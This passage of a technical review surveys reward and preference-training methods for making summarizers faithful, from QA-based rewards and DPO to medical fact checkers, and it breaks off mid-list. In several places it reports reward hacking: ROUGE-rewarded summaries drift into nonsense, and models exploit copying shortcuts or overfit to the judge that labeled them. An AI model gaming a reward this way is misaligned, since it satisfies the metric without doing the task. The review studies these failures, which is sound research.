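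The second score agreed with human ratings better than ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference. Its correlation with relevance was 0.31, against 0.18 for ROUGE-L, and its correlation with readability was 0.33, against 0.13. Scialom and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of both question scores and ROUGE-L to a small set of human ratings and used it as the reward. References therefore still influenced training through ROUGE-L and through ordinary training on reference summaries, which made up half of the objective.

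Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles from one to ten:

| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Questions and ROUGE-L, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Questions and ROUGE-L, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, also trained on the test articles | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human reference | 7.27 | 7.40 |

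The ROUGE-L row shows reward hacking. The ROUGE-L score rose from 37.4 to 41.6, but the summaries often began sensibly and then drifted into nonsense. When the reward included questions and used fitted weights, relevance improved with no clear loss of readability. The best relevance rating came from a model that had been trained on the test-set articles, without their reference summaries. That could be reasonable when the documents to be summarized are known in advance, but it isn't fair to compare this model with one that wasn't trained on those articles.

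The raters took relevance to mean capturing the important parts of the article. Candidate F would do well on relevance, and on this reward too, because its invented price doesn't stop the answering model from finding the correct answers to questions about the article. The study is therefore evidence only of better coverage.

Gunasekara and colleagues (2021), in *Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization*, tried to reduce both missing and unsupported facts by further training an ordinary abstractive summarizer with question-answering rewards. Human judges preferred the new summaries more than 30% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret alone, since the remaining judgments could be ties or losses, and the judges may have had reasons other than faithfulness for their preferences.

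### Comparing likelihoods instead of answers

The most direct attempt to train for faithfulness with questions is Nan, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*. Their scorer, QUALS, draws its questions from the generated summary, as QAGS does, but never answers them from the source. It works as follows:

1. A single language model reads the summary and writes questions together with their answers.
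2. The same model computes how probable each question-answer pair is given the summary, and how probable the same pair is given the source.
3. The scorer subtracts the first log probability from the second and averages the differences.

With *K* pairs, and ℓ for the average log probability per token, the score of summary *y* for source *x* is:

$$\text{QUALS}(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\ell(q_k,a_k\mid x)-\ell(q_k,a_k\mid y)\big]$$

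Suppose the model writes two question-answer pairs from candidate C. The pair about the date has a log probability of −0.4 given the summary and −0.6 given the notice, a difference of −0.2. For the pair about the price, the values are −0.5 and −3.0, a difference of −2.5, because nothing in the notice suggests that question or answer. The average difference is −1.35, and the price pair accounts for nearly all of it. So QUALS can still locate an error, as Nan and colleagues show with a summary about the airline AirAsia.

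QUALS was 55 times as fast as QAGS. It calculates a probability instead of answering questions and comparing the answers. A model can calculate the probability of an existing text in one pass, whereas generating a text takes one step per token.

The formula has two weaknesses as a reward. First, all the questions come from the summary, so it measures only precision, and a summary that says only "Repairs are planned" should get a nearly perfect score, close to zero. Second, because of the subtraction, the score rises both when the pairs become more probable given the source and when they become less probable given the summary. A garbled summary, from which no particular question follows, could therefore score well.

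Nan and colleagues tried QUALS as a reward in REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, but training collapsed. Their alternative, a contrastive method called CONSEQ, collects summaries with high and low QUALS scores, then trains the summarizer to make the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable.

Training was stable only when CONSEQ also compared the scores with those of the reference summaries. The formula's weaknesses suggest why. If the method compares a policy's outputs only with one another, the highest-scoring one may be the vaguest or the most garbled. A reference is at least fluent and has real content. However, using references makes CONSEQ depend on them again, including the unsupported details in XSum's references.

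Annotators found CONSEQ's summaries more factual than those from ordinary training in 18 cases and less factual in nine on XSum, and more factual in 18 and less factual in seven on CNN/DailyMail. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to nine would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to seven about 4% of the time. Together, these results are fair evidence that CONSEQ improves faithfulness itself, which neither of the 2019 studies measured. Roit and colleagues' entailment reward brought a larger gain on XSum, but they used a different summarizer and different rating questions, so the results don't show which kind of reward is better.

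### Topics instead of questions

Recent work keeps the idea of precision and recall but often drops the questions. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* has a language model list the main topics of each source document and of the summary, as words or short phrases. An embedding model turns each topic into a list of numbers, so that the similarity $M_{ij}$ between source topic *i* and summary topic *j* can be calculated. With *n* source topics and *m* summary topics:

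$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_j M_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\max_i M_{ij}$$

The reward is the harmonic mean of the two scores, averaged over the source documents, plus a separate reward for suitable length. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. On Multi-News, a dataset of news articles grouped by event, ROUGE-1 rose from 27.2 to 39.6. Training with the same length reward and a general model of human preference reached only 33.1, so better length control can't explain the whole gain.

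GPT-4.1 compared 100 pairs of summaries from each dataset, once in each order. On Multi-News, it preferred the trained model's summary to the original model's in 79 pairs with one order and 69 with the other. On Multi-XScience, where the task is to write a related-work paragraph from scientific abstracts, the counts were only 57 and 54. Human raters judged the quality of the topic labels but not the summaries.

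Topic precision is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness. It only tests whether the summary is about the right things, so a summary can score well while making false statements about all of them. Candidates A and B both have topics like "roof repairs", "Harwick" and "six-week closure", so their scores would be close even though B names the wrong building.

The study avoided entailment because SummaC's trained version sometimes scored human-written summaries lower than generated ones that closely followed the first paragraph of a source. In multi-document summarization, following one paragraph that closely is a serious failure of coverage, and an entailment reward would have encouraged it.

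### Rebuilding the missing text

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, summarize the histories of AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by calling tools such as a search engine. An agent's history soon becomes too long to reread at every step, so a second model replaces the older part with a summary. Training this summarizer requires no questions and no reference summaries:

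1. The summarizer, a model with two billion parameters, writes a summary of the older history.
2. The training program divides that history into blocks of about 512 tokens and removes half of them at random.
3. A larger model, which training leaves unchanged, tries to rebuild the missing blocks from the summary and everything still visible.
4. A language-model judge compares each rebuilt block with the original. Precision $p_i$ is the share of the rebuilt content that the original supports, and recall $r_i$ is the share of the original that the model recovered.

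If $\Omega$ is the set of removed blocks, |*S*| the length of the summary and $L_{\max}$ the longest length allowed, the reward is:

$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(r_i+p_i)-\lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

The length penalty is essential because copying the entire history would make the blocks easy to rebuild. The best results came with λ at 0.1. With stronger penalties, the summaries lost useful information.

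Zhang and colleagues tested the summaries by giving them to an agent in place of its older history. They also tried GRPO with a simpler reward, in which a judge rated the summary directly. DeepSearchQA tests web research, SWE-bench Verified tests programming, and LongMemEval-S asks questions about long conversations:

| What the model reads | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
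| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summary, no training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summary, direct rating as reward | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Summary, rebuilding as reward | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The rebuilding reward beat the direct rating on all three tests, and it cut the agent's running costs by 78% on web research and 75% on programming. But even the best summaries still lost a lot of information, scoring 30 points below the full history on the memory questions.

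The reward depends only indirectly on faithfulness. Suppose the first sentence of the Harwick notice is missing. Given candidate C, the model might include the £200,000 in the rebuilt sentence, which would lower precision. Given candidate B, it might write that the town hall will close. But the model is also given the notice's last sentence, which says that the town hall stays open, so it could ignore B's error. The judge never checks the summary itself, so a false statement lowers the reward only if it ends up in a rebuilt block. Zhang and colleagues report no human test of faithfulness.

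### Useful for the next step

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, judge a summary only by its effect on the reasoning that follows. A language model, the solver, works on a problem for about 4,000 tokens and then writes several possible continuations. A summarizer condenses the reasoning before them. Its reward, Delta-KL, depends on the probability the solver assigns to those continuations when it has only the question, the summary and the last few words of its reasoning.

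QUALS tests precision by measuring how probable text based on the summary is, given the source. Delta-KL reverses this comparison by measuring how probable text based on the full history is, given the summary, which is closer to recall.

Copying was a shortcut here too, because the last words of the reasoning are usually the best predictor of the next few, and the first version of the reward strongly favored repeating them. Cao and Xie gave more weight to the places where those last words alone predicted the continuation badly, so the summary had to include information from earlier in the reasoning.

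In one experiment, a small solver had to do 64 multiplications in a row. It got 46.9% right with its full history, 72.9% with summaries from an untrained model and 82.2% with summaries from the trained one. Keeping only the last 256 tokens of its reasoning gave 74.0%, and much of the benefit therefore came from shortening the text. Training also raised the share of summaries that included which problems were finished from 51.8% to 90.0%. On mathematics and logic puzzles, with 32,000 tokens of reasoning, the trained summarizer beat both the full history and the untrained summarizer in all nine settings.

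None of this requires a faithful summary. Suppose the solver mistakenly calculates 17 × 24 as 398 instead of 408. A faithful summary has to give 398, because the source does. A summary with 408 is unfaithful but more useful to someone who needs the right answer, and a reward for correct final answers would favor it. Delta-KL would probably favor 398 if the solver's continuations use that number. If they never use it, the Delta-KL reward would hardly change even if the summary gave 500.

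## Can scorers label preference pairs for training?

Preference training uses only the order of the scores, whereas in reinforcement learning the size of each score affects the size of the update. If a scorer gives candidates A and C scores of 0.90 and 0.40, the label is that A is better, and it would be the same if the scores were 0.52 and 0.51. This suits scorers that usually rank the better of two summaries higher, even if their numbers mean little in themselves. It also saves computing time, because researchers can score all the candidates once, before training begins. But as with GRPO, a tiny difference that may be noise can count as much as a large one, unless the researchers filter out close pairs.

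### Ranking several candidates

One way to use the order is to sort several candidates by score and train the summarizer to give the better ones a higher probability. For candidates $S_1,\dots,S_n$, sorted from best to worst, the ranking loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\sum_i\sum_{j>i}\max\big(0,\ f(S_j)-f(S_i)+(j-i)\lambda\big)$$

Here *f*(*S*) is the log probability the summarizer gives to *S*, adjusted for length because longer texts have lower probabilities. A pair adds nothing to the loss once *f* is higher for the better summary by the required margin, which grows with the distance between their ranks.

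Suppose A ranks just above B, but the summarizer's average log probability per token is −0.9 for A and −0.5 for B. With λ = 0.1, the pair's loss is −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.5, and training raises A's average and lowers B's until A's is higher by 0.1. Chen and colleagues used a similar loss to train a separate classifier, but here it trains the summarizer itself.

Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, use this loss in a system called EFactSum. On XSum, it works as follows:

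1. An ordinary PEGASUS summarizer and models from CLIFF, an earlier method for training faithful summarizers, generate candidates for each article.
2. FactCC classifies each candidate as faithful or unfaithful.
3. The system keeps the faithful candidates with the highest ROUGE scores and the unfaithful ones with the lowest, six in all.
4. Training combines the ranking loss with ordinary training on reference summaries.

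The results below include BRIO, an earlier system that uses the same kind of loss but ranks candidates by ROUGE:

| Dataset and model | FactCC (higher is better) | DAE errors (lower is better) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, ordinary training | 24.3 | 0.426 | 39.3 |
| XSum, BRIO | 21.5 | 0.452 | 40.1 |
| XSum, EFactSum | 30.5 | 0.417 | 39.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail, ordinary training | 49.1 | 0.049 | 39.4 |
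| CNN/DailyMail, BRIO | 30.4 | 0.093 | 44.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail, EFactSum | 60.7 | 0.041 | 40.9 |

Dixit and colleagues argue that EFactSum does not exploit FactCC's biases, because scores from DAE, which was not used in training, also improved. Their argument is plausible for CNN/DailyMail, where DAE errors fell by 16%. On XSum, however, the FactCC score rose by 25% in relative terms while DAE errors fell by only 2%, and only CLIFF had fewer (0.386). Copying does not explain the gains, since coverage, which measures copying, fell slightly on both datasets.

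The study has no human ratings. In one example of an improved summary, EFactSum's output says the number of migrants arriving on Lesbos had "halved", but the article says the island used to get more than 5,000 a day and had just four on Monday.

Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, did collect human ratings. They trained three models with the ranking loss on only 1,000 articles per dataset. One ranked the candidates by ROUGE, one by DAE and one by BARTScore, which measures how probable BART finds the summary given the article. An expert then judged 100 CNN/DailyMail and 200 XSum summaries per model:

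| Candidates ranked by | CNN/DailyMail, fully supported | XSum, fully supported | CNN/DailyMail, relevance (1–5) | XSum, relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 76% | 38% | 4.17 | 3.25 |
| BARTScore | 99% | 51% | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| DAE | 99% | 50% | 4.04 | 3.29 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, so the choice of scorer affects how faithful a reader finds the summaries. But the comparison doesn't include a model with ordinary training, and ranking by ROUGE probably makes a summarizer less faithful. BRIO, which ranks by ROUGE, had almost twice as many DAE errors on CNN/DailyMail as a model with ordinary training. Some of the 23-point gain may therefore come from ROUGE making its model less faithful, rather than from the other scorers making theirs more faithful.

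### The DPO loss

Most later studies train on pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has the same goal as Roit and colleagues' reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it calls the anchor the reference model, which has nothing to do with reference summaries. For any reward *r* and a KL penalty of strength β, the formula for the best possible policy becomes:

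$$P_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Solving this for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The constant *c*(*x*) is the same for every summary of a source, so it cancels out when two summaries are compared. DPO assumes that the better summary $y_w$ beats the worse one $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Putting the policy in place of the best policy gives the loss, averaged over all pairs:

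$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_{\text{policy}}(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_{\text{policy}}(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training needs no separate reward model and no new samples. Suppose a pair labels candidate A as better than candidate C, with its invented price, and β is 0.5:

| Summary | Reference model | Policy after some training | Log ratio |
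|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.69 |
| C (added price) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.69 |

The difference between the log ratios is 1.39. Multiplying it by β gives 0.69, and applying σ gives a probability of 0.67, so the loss is 0.41. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair, even if the model already assigns the better summary a much higher probability. This is because the reference terms make DPO measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model, while the ranking loss above depends on which summary has the higher probability.

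The loss depends only on the difference, so it can fall while both summaries become less probable. If A's probability dropped from 0.01 to 0.005 and C's from 0.02 to 0.0025, the difference would again be 1.39. The lost probability would go to texts outside the pair, which could be better or worse than both.

### What a wrong label does

Let *m* be the difference between the two log ratios. One training step then changes the policy's weights θ as follows:

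$$\text{update}\ \propto\ \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A wrong label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, so the update raises the probability of the summary with the invented price and lowers that of the correct one. The factor σ(−β*m*) also gives more weight to labels that contradict what the policy has learned. At the start, right and wrong labels both have a weight of 0.5. Once the policy has learned to favor summaries like A, with β*m* = 2, a correct label has a weight of 0.12 and a wrong one 0.88, about seven times as much.

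If a share *e* of the labels on similar pairs is wrong at random, the pushes cancel out when:

$$\beta m=\log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

That value is 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 0.85 when 30% are wrong and zero when 50% are wrong. Random mistakes therefore weaken the training signal but reverse it only if more than half the labels are wrong. Systematic mistakes, such as a preference for familiar but unsupported job titles, are worse because training reinforces them.

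*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem. It uses yes-or-no factuality labels to correct cases where the preference label favors the less factual of two responses.

### Always preferring beam search

*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) labels pairs without a scorer. Its method, MPO, always treats the beam search output as better than a random sample, because beam search is more faithful on average. For GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 5, which makes each word close to random. On TL;DR, the beam search outputs averaged 89.2 on AlignScore and the samples averaged 24.7.

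These labels are nearly always right, but the model learns little from the pairs, since it already avoids random text. Training raised GPT-J's AlignScore from 89.2 to 91.6 on TL;DR. Across three models and two datasets, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 points. When Choi and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the near-random text counted as better, GPT-J's score fell only to 87.6.

Replacing the random samples with greedy search outputs reduced GPT-J's AlignScore to 52.0 and its ROUGE-L from 26.7 to 0.9, so its summaries had almost no words in common with the references. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two summaries in each pair, since a greedy search output shares far more words with a beam search output than a random sample does.

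The labels are also a likely cause. Beam search may be more faithful on average, but many of these pairs are nearly identical, and for those the rule may be little better than chance at picking the more faithful summary. In Wan and colleagues' human ratings on XSum, greedy search even had slightly more error-free summaries than beam search.

The human test does not establish that MPO improves faithfulness. Ten students compared MPO's summaries of 100 TL;DR posts with those from a model trained on human preferences. AlignScore scored MPO's summary higher for half of the posts and the other model's higher for the rest. The students preferred MPO's summary 51 times. They judged only MPO's summary inconsistent with the post 29 times, only the other model's 36 times, both 25 times and neither 10 times. If the two models were equally consistent, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 29 would occur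 by chance nearly half the time. The test did not include the original model.

The test is more informative about AlignScore. The students' overall preference matched its ranking in 69 of the 100 pairs, even though each pair had one summary scoring above 0.5 and one scoring at or below it. A scorer used to label pairs with closer scores would probably do worse, although faithfulness was only one of the things the students considered.

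Choi and colleagues also repeated the training for three rounds, using each new model's beam search outputs as the better summaries. The summaries copied more from the posts with each round. In one example, the last round's summary began with the post's title word for word. Beam search outputs already stay close to the source, so a rule that always favors them also rewards copying.

### Near-identical pairs and two scorers

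Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, use similar pairs deliberately but let scorers choose the better summary:

1. The model writes two similar summaries of each source, either the two most probable beam search outputs or the top beam search output and the greedy one.
2. SBERTScore finds the source sentence closest in meaning to each summary sentence and averages the similarities. The trained version of SummaC scores entailment.
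3. If both scorers rank the same summary higher, it becomes the better one in the pair. If they disagree, the pair is discarded.
4. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs.

Similar pairs help because DPO compares the probabilities of whole summaries. Candidates A and B for the Harwick notice both begin "Roof repairs will shut Harwick". The probabilities of these shared words cancel out exactly, so much of the update falls on the choice between "library" and "town hall". In a pair with different wording throughout, the update also changes style, length and choice of topic. But if a similar pair is labelled wrongly, the update is just as concentrated on that choice and teaches the model to write "town hall".

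Results for BART on XSum suggest that the labels matter more than the similarity. Before this training, its AlignScore was 61.9:

| Summaries in each pair | Similarity | AlignScore with MPO's labels | AlignScore with two scorers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two best beam search outputs | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Beam search and greedy search | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Beam search and random sample | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

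Similar pairs were useless or harmful with MPO's labels, but they worked much better than dissimilar pairs with the scorers' labels. Similarity alone therefore can't explain the collapse that Choi and colleagues saw.

The scorers disagreed on between 27% and 37% of pairs, which were discarded. The disagreement rate doesn't determine how accurate the remaining labels are. If each scorer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs, and 94% of the remaining labels are correct. If each is right only 65% of the time but they often make the same mistakes, they could still disagree on 32% of pairs, with only 72% of the remaining labels correct. Shared mistakes are likely here because both scorers compare summary sentences with individual source sentences, which favors wording close to the source.

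Filtering still seems worthwhile, since it raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and pair type. The largest gain was for BART on XSum, from 78.5 to 86.6 with pairs of beam search outputs. Four of the five exceptions were on TL;DR, where BART and GPT-J did slightly better without filtering.

The main results cover four models. GPT-4o-mini also compared summaries of 500 sources per dataset from before and after training, judging their overall quality:

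| Model | XSum, AlignScore | XSum, trained version preferred | TL;DR, AlignScore | TL;DR, trained version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 51.4% | 84.9 → 94.2 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 44.2% | 89.6 → 93.8 | 46.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 86.1 → 88.7 | 42.0% | 91.4 → 93.5 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7B) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 39.0% | 89.1 → 90.9 | 40.8% |

The largest gains are for BART and GPT-J on XSum. Both had been trained on XSum's unreliable references, while LLaMA and DeepSeek were only instructed to summarize. Much of the improvement may therefore come from undoing what BART and GPT-J learned from those references. Ye and colleagues emphasize that BART caught up with much larger models. Its AlignScore did catch up, but LLaMA gained only 2.6 points on XSum and DeepSeek only 0.7.

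GPT-4o-mini preferred the original summaries in seven of the eight comparisons, and the exception was nearly even. It often explained that the originals had more detail. Ye and colleagues accept that their models leave out details that might be wrong, as Roit and colleagues' policy did. GPT-4o-mini also judged more summaries error-free after training, so the models may have become both more faithful and less informative.

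No human readers judged these outputs. AlignScore is a better check than SummaC would be because it wasn't used to label the pairs, but it matches summary sentences to the source in a similar way. The study also doesn't measure copying, so it is unclear how much of BART's 25-point gain a human reader would see.

### Adding errors on purpose

Another way to avoid wrong labels is to create the worse summary by adding errors to a good one. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) have a language model replace names and other entities in a reference summary with false ones, then paraphrase some sentences and add unsupported information. The original is always labelled the better summary, which is correct as long as the reference is faithful.

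DPO worked better when the worse summary in each pair had small changes rather than large ones. For Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, supervised training on the references gave a faithfulness score of 0.73. DPO raised it to 0.77 when the worse summaries had false entities and light additions, but the score was only 0.71 when heavy rewriting replaced the light additions. Lakara and colleagues suggest that when the two summaries differ in style, the model learns the style of the better one instead of its faithfulness.

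The benefit also shrank as the models grew. DPO beat supervised training by 0.04 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.02 at 1.5 billion, but the scores were equal at 3 billion (0.93) and 7 billion (0.96). Larger models probably make few errors as obvious as a false name, so training on these pairs does little to improve them.

### Coarse and detailed feedback from language models

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, use language models as judges. They collected summaries of 14,000 documents from 13 summarizers, ranging from BART to GPT-4 Turbo, and tested four kinds of feedback:

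- **Weak overall score:** Llama 3 8B gives each summary one score from 1 to 5.
- **Strong overall score:** Llama 3 70B does the same.
- **Three scores:** Llama 3 70B gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness.
- **Detailed checks:** Llama 3 70B checks every sentence for errors and looks for key facts from the reference summary. The results are percentages for the same three qualities.

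The better summary in a pair must score at least 4 points or 80%, and the worse one must score at least 1 point or 20 percentage points lower. For the last two kinds of feedback, these thresholds apply to the average of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, so the label does not always favor the more faithful summary. A summary with 75% faithfulness and 100% on the other two qualities averages 92%, so it would be preferred over one with 100% faithfulness, 60% completeness and 50% conciseness, which averages 70%.

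Coarse scores produced poor preference pairs. Llama 3 70B gave nearly all summaries from modern language models 4 or 5 points, so the worse summary in a pair usually came from an older model like BART. This happened in 81% of pairs with three scores, compared with 31% with detailed checks. A model can learn to tell such pairs apart by style alone. The detailed checks also correlated better with human ratings (0.65) than the three scores (0.59) or the weak overall score (0.36).

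Song and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 92,000 pairs from each kind of feedback. They then measured the share of summary sentences that were faithful, according to the judge that had labeled most of the pairs, a different judge, and human annotators:

| Feedback used for training | Llama 3 70B as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
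| Weak overall score | 83.6% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| Strong overall score | 87.8% | 88.0% | 94.7% |
| Three scores | 88.9% | 88.1% | 92.5% |
| Detailed checks | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| None, but with the larger Llama 3 70B | 93.1% | 92.5% | 95.3% |

In all three columns, a weak judge made the model less faithful and detailed checks helped most. Detailed checks raised faithfulness by 6.7 points as scored by the labeling judge, 3.7 as scored by GPT-4o, and 7.8 as scored by human annotators. The gap between the first two figures looks like partial overfitting to the labeling judge, but given the human scores, it does not mean that the gain beyond 3.7 points was illusory.

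The human evaluation covered only 70 documents per model, and GPT-4o is not a fully independent check. It followed the same sentence-by-sentence procedure that produced the labels, and both it and the labeling judge may accept unsupported details that are true and appeared in their training data. The evidence that the small trained model beats Llama 3 70B is also weaker for faithfulness than for overall quality. On faithfulness, the labeling judge rated the two models equally, GPT-4o rated the larger one higher, and people rated the smaller one higher.

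The advantage of detailed checks comes partly from finer scores and partly from key facts in the reference summaries, which the coarse ratings don't use. These facts provide extra information about what a summary should include. The automatic evaluation also uses key facts from the same kind of source to score completeness and conciseness.

The gain in faithfulness does not seem to come from copying more of the source. Abstractiveness, the average share of a summary's word sequences that don't occur in the source, fell only from 69.6% to 69.1%. Supervised training on the best summary of each document raised faithfulness less, to 89.4%, and reduced abstractiveness to 58.8%.

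Training on preference pairs chosen for faithfulness alone raised faithfulness to 94.2% and lowered completeness only slightly, from 58.3% to 57.7%. Choosing pairs for conciseness alone lowered completeness to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the detailed labels lowered faithfulness to 84.2%, though Song and colleagues suspect their reward model was too weak.

### Judging a model's own drafts

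*Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model being trained write both summaries of a recording, so the pairs don't contrast an old model with a new one. GPT-4.1 picks the better summary, and pairs without a clear preference are discarded. Earlier training had taught the model to produce repetitive or hallucinated text that another model scored highly. Since GPT-4.1 makes one overall judgment, many labels may reflect repetition or structure more than faithfulness.

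*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) has a model write discharge instructions from hospital notes and then revise its draft using a hallucination detector's findings. DPO then trains the model to prefer the revision to the draft. Like MPO's rule for beam search, this assumes that one way of producing a text always gives the more faithful result. If the detector wrongly flags a correct dose and the revision removes it, training on the pair teaches the model to omit information a patient needs.

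## Do medical fact checkers make useful rewards?

Medicine is a hard test for a faithfulness reward because one word can reverse a finding. If a summary of a chest X-ray turns "no effusion" into "effusion" (fluid around the lungs), a patient may get treatment they don't need. Scorers built for news also struggle with clinical language. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) tried BERTScore on radiology reports and found that it transferred poorly. But X-ray reports cover a limited set of findings, so a program can check each one, and doctors can judge the results.

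### A reversed finding

A radiology report describes the image in a detailed "findings" section and sums it up in a short "impression". Suppose a radiologist's impression reads: "The heart is enlarged, as on the previous film. No pleural effusion." CheXpert, a rule-based program, extracts the status of 14 observations from such a text. Zhang and colleagues used nine of them for one of their two hospitals, including enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and pleural effusion. If $v_i$ is the value of observation *i* in the reference summary and $\hat v_i$ its value in the generated one, factual accuracy is the share of the *m* observations that match:

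$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[v_i=\hat v_i]$$

Here are two generated summaries, scored against the radiologist's with nine observations:

| Generated summary | Correct? | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart is enlarged, as on the previous film. Pleural effusion. | no | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Unchanged cardiomegaly without pleural effusion. | yes | 0.24 | 1.00 |

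Dropping "No" barely lowers the word overlap, but the checker detects that a finding changed and can identify which one. The correct summary uses different words and gets a very low overlap score, so a ROUGE reward would favor the false summary.

Factual accuracy also misses some errors. The reversed finding lowers the score by only a ninth, since the other eight observations still match. Zhang and colleagues count an uncertain finding as present, so changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" doesn't lower the score. Wrong adjectives, such as "large" for "small", don't lower it either.

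### Rewarding agreement on findings

Zhang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on about 90,000 reports from Stanford University Hospital and another on 84,000 from Rhode Island Hospital. They combined three losses, one each for ROUGE-L, factual accuracy and the likelihood of the reference summary:

$$\mathcal{L}=0.97\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROUGE}}+0.97\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}+0.03\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}$$

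The likelihood term keeps the text readable. The evaluation score is the average of the F1 scores for each observation, calculated over the whole test set. A model that always reported rare diseases as absent would still score well on plain accuracy.

| Training | Stanford, ROUGE-L | Stanford, factual F1 | Rhode Island, ROUGE-L | Rhode Island, factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
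| With ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| With factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| With both | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

Most of the gain in factual F1 came without a medical checker. On the Stanford reports, the ROUGE reward alone added 7.3 points, and adding the factual reward contributed only 1.3 more. The same program, CheXpert, supplied both the factual reward and the evaluation.

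Two radiologists then compared summaries of 50 Stanford reports without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often they ranked the model trained with both rewards higher or lower than the alternative; the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Compared with | Correct and complete | Fluency | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on likelihood only | 31% higher, 14% lower | 7% higher, 33% lower | 48% higher, 28% lower |
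| Radiologist's own summary | 23% higher, 28% lower | 17% higher, 29% lower | 44% higher, 39% lower |

If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 14 would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That slightly overstates the evidence, because both radiologists judged the same 50 reports. The summaries probably became more correct and complete, and somewhat less fluent. But the radiologists never saw summaries from the model trained with ROUGE alone, so we can't tell from their ratings what the medical checker contributed.

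The summaries also became less generic. The model trained only on likelihood wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its outputs, compared with 24% for the model trained with both rewards and 17% for radiologists. Roit and colleagues' entailment reward had made news summaries vaguer. Rewarding factual accuracy discourages vagueness because leaving out a finding lowers the score as much as inventing one.

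### Predicting the facts of an unseen reference

A reward can use reference summaries because they exist for the training reports. A reranker has to choose a summary for a new report that has no reference yet. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *FactReranker*, get around this by predicting the facts that the reference would contain:

1. BART generates ten candidate summaries by beam search.
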